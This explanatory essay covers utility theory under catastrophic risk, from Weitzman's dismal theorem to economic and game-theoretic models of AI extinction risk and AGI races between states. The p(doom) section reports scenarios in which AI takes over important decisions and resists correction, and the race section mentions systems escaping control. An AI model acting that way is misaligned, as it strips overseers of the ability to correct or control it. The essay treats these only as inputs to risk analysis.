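In the standard damage formula, d is 2, and in a well-known model of the climate's sensitivity, g is 2. With those values, γ must be below 1.5 for expected utility to be finite. If it isn't, and no policy makes the tail thinner, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity and the theory can't rank them, just as an infinitely bad death made all risks of dying equally bad.

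This version needs a fat tail in actual temperatures, which Millner himself doubts, because the more sensitive the climate is, the longer it takes to finish warming. In his simple model, a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than a constant times √t within t years, however sensitive the climate. He thinks the damage formula could still produce the infinity. The usual formula leaves people something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some temperature the planet might reach, expected utility is minus infinity for any γ of at least 1, even without a fat tail.

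### How fat a tail the theorem needs

Nordhaus, whose climate model DICE had supported more gradual emissions cuts than the Stern Review, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that many uncertain situations do not meet the theorem's conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he shows that if the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to cᵏ, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as γ is below k + 1. The theorem therefore applies only if the tail is very fat or the agent is very averse to risk.

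To estimate k, Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. Taking k to be about 3, he finds that γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which he considers higher than people's observed aversion to risk. Other economists are less sure, and values of 2 to 5 are common in finance and macroeconomics. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate of k was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. The countries in his sample could also trade with the rest of the world, get aid from it or send refugees there, which the world as a whole could not do.

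He also criticizes the way Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Averaging their 95th percentiles is right only if they all used the same data. Otherwise each study adds information, and the combined estimate should be more certain than a typical study's.

Millner questions the starting probabilities for s. Maximum entropy, another standard way to represent ignorance, makes them fall exponentially instead of as a power of s. The average in the example above would still be infinite, because exp(2s²) grows faster than an exponential shrinks. It becomes finite only if the probabilities fall about as fast as exp(−2s²) or stop at some maximum, and either assumption requires knowledge that isn't in the data.

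### What the worst case is worth

The more promising replies reject CRRA utility when consumption is near zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption unless we spend $10 trillion to deflect it. With γ above 1, society would pay even if the probability of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He thinks this is absurd, and that near-zero consumption should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

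In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2011) argues for a limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth. With such a limit, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. Suppose one forecast gives a 5% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and another gives a 3% chance of that and a 1% chance of a fall to a thousandth. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 at a tenth of today's level and 1,000,000 at a thousandth. The bad outcomes then add 5 to the expected value of an extra unit under the first forecast and 10,003 under the second. If no unit can be worth more than 100, they add 5 under the first and 4 under the second.

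Millner gets a finite answer with a smoother change, adding a constant v to consumption. For γ = 2 this amounts to u(c) = −1/(v + c), so zero consumption has a utility of −1/v. But in one of his calculations, with γ = 4, the price of a secure unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as v goes from 0.001 to 1. The price changes little when v is above 1, but choosing a value that large needs justification.

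He argues that any floor on utility makes very unlikely outcomes irrelevant when we compare policies rather than put a price on one. He relies on Chichilnisky's proof about rare events, but the pill example showed that the proof doesn't establish this. If the floor is −1,000,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it contributes −1,000 to expected utility, which can easily change which of two policies ranks higher.

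Average utility across a society may have no lower bound even if each person's utility does. Millner imagines people who all have bounded utility functions but differ in how steeply their utility falls as consumption approaches zero. Their average utility can be minus infinity at a positive level of consumption, because a few extremely cautious people outweigh everyone else. His example needs a population with no most cautious member, but real populations always have one. The average in a real population could still depend mostly on a handful of people, and a small survey would probably miss them.

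Millner also finds it "manifestly absurd" to discuss consumption near zero without considering that people would die. Weitzman's function makes sense only as the average utility of whoever is alive. Under an average, adding a person with a miserable life can count as an improvement if everyone else is even worse off. Millner prefers to subtract a fixed critical level from each person's utility and add up the results. An empty world then has a value of zero, so the loss from extinction is only the value that the future would otherwise have had.

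The philosopher John Broome objects more directly that a finite species can suffer only finite losses, because there are only so many people and each has only so much to lose. This seems right as a reply to the infinity, but the finite loss may still be huge. If extinction would cost the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent considered, even a very small probability of it would dominate most calculations.

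Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars. Those ideas hold up better against these objections than the theorem does. Every critic who removes the infinity has to specify how bad the worst case is, and the recommended policy changes with that number over a wide range of values.

### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman lists about half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, runaway computer systems and the strangelets that worried people at Brookhaven. If society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove one such risk, it can't give up that much again for a second. By the formula above, with λ at 1,000, it would give up about 91% to remove two.

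Martin and Pindyck (2015) explain in *Averting Catastrophes* why cost-benefit analysis gives wrong answers when it evaluates large risks one at a time. Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen, each of which will halve future consumption. With γ at 2 and no discounting, total utility over the two periods is −1 − 4 = −5. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them. It would give up only 33% if the other didn't exist, because future consumption would then be less scarce and so less valuable. It would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the 40% for each.

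Suppose that preventing each one costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the usual test, since 40% is more than 35%. But total utility is −4.62 if society prevents one catastrophe and −4.73 if it prevents both. Society should therefore prevent exactly one, even though the two are identical. People are poorer after paying for the first project, so paying for the second lowers their utility more.

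Starting with the best project and working down the list can also miss the best plan. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three is better than preventing the first alone, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two.

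Using rough figures for seven real dangers, Martin and Pindyck find that if γ is 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and climate catastrophe. If γ is 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They assume that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and destroys 20% of consumption on average. Society would pay 4.8% of consumption to prevent it if γ is 2 and 18% if γ is 4, because a higher γ gives more weight to rare but severe losses.

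This method works only if the tails aren't too fat. With Martin and Pindyck's figures for the climate, expected utility is minus infinity once γ reaches 5. So they have not solved Weitzman's problem, but their argument applies to anyone who has settled on finite numbers.

### The St Petersburg game

Gains can cause the same trouble as losses. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of getting 2ⁿ ducats is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible result adds exactly 1 to the expected payment:

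1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Yet hardly anyone would pay even 50 ducats to play. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount. For a player with no other wealth, the game is then worth 4 ducats.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that this only postpones the problem. If a utility function has no upper limit, we can choose larger prizes so that the nth one has a utility of 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. One can object that no casino could pay such prizes. If the bank has only a trillion ducats, the expected payment in the original game is about 41 ducats. This objection is weaker when the prizes are years of happy life, or future people, and nobody knows the maximum.

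The dismal theorem is this game with losses in place of gains. Suppose society's consumption halves with every toss up to and including the first heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, consumption ends at 1/2ⁿ of today's level. With γ at 2, the utility of that outcome is −2ⁿ, and the expected utility of the game is minus infinity. Average consumption in the game is a third of today's level, but an expected-utility maximizer would rather have a billionth of today's level for certain.

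Unlimited utility also conflicts with continuity if games with infinite expected utility count as prizes. Continuity requires some lottery between such a game and a poor outcome to be exactly as good as a pleasant outcome. But any chance of playing the game, however small, gives the lottery infinite expected utility, provided the poor outcome isn't infinitely bad. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this conflict because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

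### Pascal's mugging

An agent can get into difficulty even in a finite game. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic powers to give Pascal an enormous number of extra days of happy life.

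Suppose the money in the wallet is worth one happy day, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10¹⁶. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days, the offer is worth 100 days on average, and Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the promise. Pascal is safe only if his probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow. But the mugger can name a number such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ in a few words, and it is hard to see what could justify Pascal in being that certain the mugger is lying.

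If Pascal's utility has an upper limit, the mugger can't always persuade him by promising a larger prize. If no prize can be worth more than a trillion times the wallet, Pascal can refuse any offer with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest. An upper limit also removes the infinite value of the St Petersburg game, and a lower limit removes the infinity in Weitzman's theorem.

The drawback of bounded utility is that very large differences eventually count for almost nothing. Suppose the utility of N happy lives is N/(N + 10 billion), which can never reach 1. Going from no lives to 10 billion raises utility by 0.5. Going from 10 trillion to 20 trillion adds a thousand times as many lives but raises utility by only about 0.0005. An agent already near a lower limit would care similarly little about making a terrible situation far worse.

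Such an agent's choices can also depend on people they don't affect. Offered a safe future with 10 billion lives or an even chance of 25 billion or none, it takes the safe future, which has an expected utility of 0.5 compared with 0.36 for the gamble. If it then learns that 10 trillion happy people live in a distant galaxy, it prefers to gamble with everyone on Earth, because utility is almost a straight line on that part of the curve. It seems wrong that their survival depends on the population of a galaxy nobody can reach. Adding up lives without a limit avoids this problem but makes the agent vulnerable to the mugger.

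### A future with no expected value

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has argued that if we simply add up the value of all lives, the expected value of humanity's future may not exist, which would be a worse problem than domination by tiny chances. Suppose that for each positive whole number n, the future has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of being worth 2ⁿ and the same chance of being worth −2ⁿ. Each good possibility adds 1/2 to the expected value, so together they add up to infinity. The bad ones add up to minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined.

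If saving a life makes each of these futures better by 1, the expected value is still undefined, so an agent that compares only expected values can't rank saving the life as an improvement. Wilkinson thinks our evidence plausibly supports a distribution with an undefined expected value, because the probabilities of very good and very bad futures don't fall fast enough as those futures become more extreme. If so, anyone who adds up value impartially and ranks options by expected value alone must conclude that no real option is better than any other.

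We might compare two options possibility by possibility, which gives the right answer about the life. But most real choices also change which futures are likely. Wilkinson argues that several existing extensions of expected value theory can't handle the distribution he describes. He proposes a stronger extension that may rank such options while still adding up value without a limit.

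## Economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction

Weitzman's infinity arose because CRRA utility has no lowest value. When γ is above 1, this utility also has an upper limit, which matters when one technology might make people immensely rich or kill them all. Economists have begun to treat advanced AI as such a technology. AI that can do research might greatly speed up economic growth, but many AI researchers warn that it could also cause human extinction.

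In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Jones asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. Jones mainly wants to find out what the answer depends on, and does not claim to know it exactly.

### One in seven

In a simplified version of his problem, extinction has a utility of 0, present consumption is 1, and a year of life at that level has a utility of 6. AI either causes extinction at once, with probability p, or permanently raises consumption to c. Society should use it if

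(1 − p) · u(c) + p · 0 > 6

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/u(c), or 1 minus the ratio of present to future utility.

With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c. Fifty times today's consumption has a utility of 9.91, which justifies a risk of 1 − 6/9.91, or about 39%. With γ at 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where the 7 is there to make present life come out at 6. Fifty times today's consumption now has a utility of only 6.98 and justifies a risk of 14%. Other amounts give:

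| Consumption after AI | Logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 times | 39% | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| A million times | 70% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 13 |

With γ at 2, utility always stays below 7. Present life has a utility of 6, so unlimited wealth would add 1 and extinction would take away 6, which makes the gamble worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

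In Jones's first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% risk of losing something worth that much offsets a 10% gain in a year's consumption. A year of life starts out worth six years of consumption and becomes worth more as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, the AI runs for four and a half years, people end up 57% richer, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the cutoff falls to five years of consumption, which is below the starting value of six, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures.

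His second model has a single risk, at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The largest acceptable risks are:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% is half of one in seven because ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the upper limit, and at Jones's discount rate it provides half of the possible gain without any risk from AI.

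### Where the 6 comes from

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average annual consumption of $40,000. Economists estimate such values partly from wages. If workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000 more pay, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists also use surveys in which people state how much they would pay for a little more safety.

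Jones needs this evidence because choices between amounts of consumption can reveal γ but not how bad death is. Adding a constant to the utility of every level of consumption doesn't change those choices, but it does change how much risk is acceptable if the utility of extinction stays at 0. If γ is 2 and no constant is added, utility is always negative, so extinction would be better than any life.

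AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper on the prices of AI stocks, and they set consumption after extinction at zero. With γ at 4 and no constant in the utility function, this gives extinction a utility of minus infinity, although the agents' price formulas leave it out. In the preface, Chen counts this among the agents' errors and prefers to leave consumption after extinction undefined.

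With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth on offer, the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 1/(1 + u), where u is the utility of present life and extinction has utility 0. This limit is 99% if u is 0.01, 91% if u is 0.1, one in seven if u is 6, and 1.6% if u is 60. Setting extinction at 0 does not by itself change the limit, since utilities of −6 for extinction, 0 for present life and 1 for unlimited wealth also give one in seven. The limit depends on how far extinction lies below present life, compared with how far the future with AI lies above it.

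Von Neumann and Morgenstern would find that ratio by asking what chance of extinction the agent would accept in exchange for the better future. But Jones is trying to answer that question, so he has to get the ratio from elsewhere.

Under his choice, when γ is 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of present consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The function therefore ranks any poorer life below death, though many people live on less and want to go on living. With logarithmic utility, it reaches zero at about $100 a year.

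Jones also points out that people with different incomes should accept different levels of risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average has a utility of 5 and should accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited wealth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 7%, though everyone would face the same risk of extinction.

### From a risky job to the end of humanity

A worker who dies in an accident leaves behind a family, colleagues and a country, and the extra pay may go to the children, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. In Jones's model this makes no difference, because every individual has a 10% chance of dying whether 10% of the population is sure to die or there is a 10% chance that everyone will. He notes that many people feel the two risks are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

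Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain one reason for the difference. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of dying in a given year and humanity has a 1% chance of extinction. A purely selfish person treats the two risks the same and discounts next year's consumption by about 2%. Someone who values descendants' consumption as much as their own, in a family where births replace deaths, discounts it by only 1%, because children make up for the family's ordinary deaths but not for extinction. Pay for dangerous work therefore leaves out part of what such a person would lose from extinction.

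They add that people who learn of a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This argument is plausible for precautions whose benefits come in a century, but weak for precautions against something that might happen next year.

Another problem is that the wage evidence concerns risks of death of around one in 10,000. A worker who accepts $1,000 for such a risk would not accept $10 million to die for certain. Jones's utility function allows for this, because each extra dollar adds less utility, but nobody has tested its formula on risks of 10% or 30%. The refusals in the pill experiment suggest that answers about small risks don't always follow such formulas.

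### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, arrive at far smaller acceptable risks. Among AI researchers, "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner break it down into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that, if they don't, they do so later and the AI resists correction (p₄). Then

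p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, p(doom) is about 19%. The scenarios behind p₃ and p₄ include an AI that provides what people consume but not something they need to survive, such as fresh water. In another scenario, an AI ignores side effects of growth that build up slowly. In a third, an AI that everyone depends on stops working.

Takeover is also what makes very fast growth possible in their model, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. Growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and, in their main case, 30% with one. They use the utility function

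u(C) = (C¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. Life at subsistence has a utility of 0, the same as extinction. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that:

- society should accept an immediate, one-time risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%;
- if extinction is certain to follow eventually, society should accept the takeover only if extinction is at least 196 years away;
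- if the annual risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never accept it.

The limit on the one-time risk is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

Much of the gap between these figures and Jones's comes from where utility is set to zero. The formula gives the limits on the one-time risk if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With American consumption at about $56,000 a person, subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. If subsistence is a sixteenth of present consumption, with γ still at 1.5, a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. When γ is 2, valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the limit from 0.001% to about 8%.

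A CRRA utility function with γ well above 1 cannot both fit the wage evidence on the value of life and avoid ranking poor people's lives below death. Jones's choice of zero utility fits the wage evidence but ranks poor people's lives below death. Growiec and Prettner's choice avoids that ranking but implies a value of life far above anything in the wage evidence.

Growiec and Prettner take γ from estimates of how individuals behave, including how they spread consumption over time, and acknowledge that they don't know whether it also describes how much existential risk humanity would accept. They also don't know how to combine people's differing attitudes, and the decision may in any case fall to a few politicians and company heads with unusually low risk aversion. They call this "uncharted territory" and suggest that later work use preferences that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes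 to time.

### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person.

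What society should actually spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending is worthwhile only if

ξ · T · W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of output. Jones sets ξ at 1/2 and T at 10, and W is about 0.6, so their product is about 3. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If life is worth half as much, the best plan is to spend 8.3%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the product is 0.3 and society should spend nothing.

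Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. None of these calculations gives any weight to people not yet born.

Growiec and Prettner estimate willingness to pay without asking what the money would achieve. With logarithmic utility and growth of 30%, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This would put people only about seven years behind, because consumption grows eightfold in that time. The zero point matters less here, since the answer is still about 80% with present life valued at 6.

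Both papers support spending far more on AI safety than the roughly $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for 2020. Jones's 15.8% is much less secure, because ξ is a guess. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

Gan's own approach does not assign a value to catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He assumes a maximum monthly risk and, because a rival might catch up, a maximum delay to a developer's schedule. In his main plan, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its usual path to more capable AI. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, the total risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not say whether the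 reduction in risk is worth that loss.

Whoever sets the ceiling still has to make that comparison. The AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed such ceilings, gives 1% a month as an example. That would allow a total risk of 26% over 30 months, which is more than would be worth taking for unlimited wealth under Jones's function with γ at 2.

### Longer lives and later generations

Extra years of life can add utility without the upper limit that applies to extra consumption. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and left consumption unchanged, life would still be worth 6 a year, but for twice as long, so a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable whatever γ is. In Jones's second model, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. The effect is smaller than in the simple case because he discounts the later years.

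Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He supposes that AI far beyond human ability could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, for an average of 1,400 more years instead of 40. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If they gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. A discount rate of 3% would lower the 97% limit to about 44%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and in many of his cases a short delay to make the AI safer is worthwhile.

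Including future generations makes no difference in the simplified formula, because it multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number. In the collider case, by contrast, the benefit of the experiment stayed the same however many future people were at risk.

If the economy would keep growing without AI, later generations will be rich anyway, and AI only makes them rich sooner. The less society discounts the future, the less getting rich sooner is worth compared with what extinction would destroy. With γ at 2 and AI offering infinite consumption, Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he lowers the discount rate, and it approaches zero as he lowers the rate further.

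This reverses if AI also lengthens lives. At the same low discount rate, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk of extinction to 91%. Because Jones holds the birth rate constant, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. He also gives an example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time. A society that adds up everyone's utility would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

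Both results assume that without AI people would never live longer than they do now, although Jones lets consumption grow without it. Suppose instead that humanity will last another 10,000 years, that births stay constant, and that ordinary medicine would double the length of life in 200 years. If AI could double it today, and we count all years equally, the future is worth 20,000 with AI and 19,800 without. The largest acceptable risk of extinction is then 1%.

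## A race between states to build advanced AI

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth, as if one body decided for everyone. If the United States and China are both trying to build advanced AI, neither can set the level of risk alone. A state that holds back may still be destroyed if its rival's system escapes control, or fall under the rival's power if the system works. How it should act therefore depends on how it ranks defeat against catastrophe and what it expects the rival to do.

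*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, disputes the usual argument for racing, which is that if we don't build the technology, someone else will, and that would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the version that appeals to national self-interest. Its supporters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control over everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task. In 2024 a commission advised the US Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

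### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first write this view down as a prisoner's dilemma, with State A's payoff first in each cell:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the dominant strategy for both states, as Hawk was for Adam and Eve, so each ends up with a payoff of 2 when each could have had 3.

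They then revise the payoffs in three steps:

1. A joint race drops from 2 to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. By a catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 100 million people, or something comparably bad.
2. Racing alone drops from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Rivals can steal the system, sabotage the data centres or stay only slightly behind.
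3. Joint restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce the dangers further.

They write that racing is no longer dominant after the second step. But it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Only the third step changes this advice, and it is the weakest step. It raises the value of joint restraint partly because states have ways to bring it about, but that is a reason to expect joint restraint rather than to value it more.

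*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a better reason for the same change, which is that racing alone is dangerous too. The paper accepts the racers' assumption that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let a state defeat any army. A rival would then have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overturn their own democracy. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races.

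Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state does best by doing what its rival does, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both states prefer joint restraint, but either will race if it expects the other to.

The four outcomes can come in other orders too:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Game | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|
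| Race alone, joint restraint, joint race, restraint alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| Joint restraint, race alone, joint race, restraint alone | Trust dilemma | Do what the rival does |
| Race alone, joint restraint, restraint alone, joint race | Chicken | Do the opposite |
| Joint restraint, race alone, restraint alone, joint race | No common name | Hold back |

In the last two rows, a state would rather let its rival win than join a race that might kill everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but set the point aside.

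The ranking of outcomes determines which game the states are in. In a trust dilemma, though, a state that is unsure about its rival can't decide what to do from the ranking alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint is better if the chance that the rival races is below 2/3. Replacing the 5 with 3.1 keeps the order but lowers the limit to 1/11. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond the order, so neither limit should be relied on yet.

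With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the limit is 8/9. They conclude that the two states could trust an agreement even if inspections were far from perfect, because the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and a joint race is so wide. That conclusion depends on cardinal utilities, and the payoff of 10 they use is only an illustration.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about inspections is stronger. In a trust dilemma, a state breaks an agreement only because it fears that the other side will. Inspections can remove that fear without changing any payoff. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to spot, since it would need enormous data centres and be distinct from civilian AI. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed far less computing power.

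### Putting a price on losing control

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of modelling with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, builds on that work but allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. In their model, a safe win has a utility of 1 and a safe loss has a utility of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If either state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, both states lose C. The outcomes they consider range from a permanent loss of human control to extinction.

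Each state either pauses or races. A winner that paused is certain to keep control, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing it. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays only a small part. A state that races against a paused rival then wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. The expected utilities are:

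| | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses | 0.5 | 0.82 · (0.85 − 0.15 · C) |
| Rival races | 0.182 − 0.123 · C | 0.425 − 0.15 · C |

If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each does better by matching the other, so the game is a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing, even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

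Each threshold corresponds to the largest chance of catastrophe a state would accept to turn certain defeat into victory. That chance is 39% when C is 1.6 and 10% when C is 8.9, so a government that would accept at most 20% is in the trust dilemma.

The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the other state does. The other state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those values of C, the leader pauses while the other state races.

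Other assumptions move the thresholds between equal states a long way:

| Assumptions | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21 |

The last row looks odd because a riskier race makes it harder to justify pausing alone. This happens because, in the model, the safety that a racing state gives up also determines how much speed it gains, so a risk of 30% comes with a larger head start.

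The 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of that severity. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these numbers measures how much risk racing adds compared with pausing, which is the input the model requires. The formulas also treat a joint "pause" as an agreement to develop AI carefully rather than a ban, since one of the two states still wins, safely, after it.

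Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of this evidence shows that more people think a catastrophe is likely, which is relevant to the 15%. C is how bad a state would find the catastrophe compared with losing the race, which a poll about whether AI threatens humanity doesn't measure.

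Two models from RAND reach similar conclusions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, exceeds the first mover's advantage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

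### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Two states can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so is the leader. Let V be the value of AGI that works, π the chance that it works safely, D the loss to each state if it doesn't, I the cost of deploying it, and S the follower's share of the value. The payoffs are

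leader: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

follower: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

A state prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − π) · D is in both, because ruin strikes the follower as hard as the leader. Subtracting one line from the other removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S) · π · V − I > 0

so the state deploys as soon as V is above I / ((1 − 2S) · π), however large D is.

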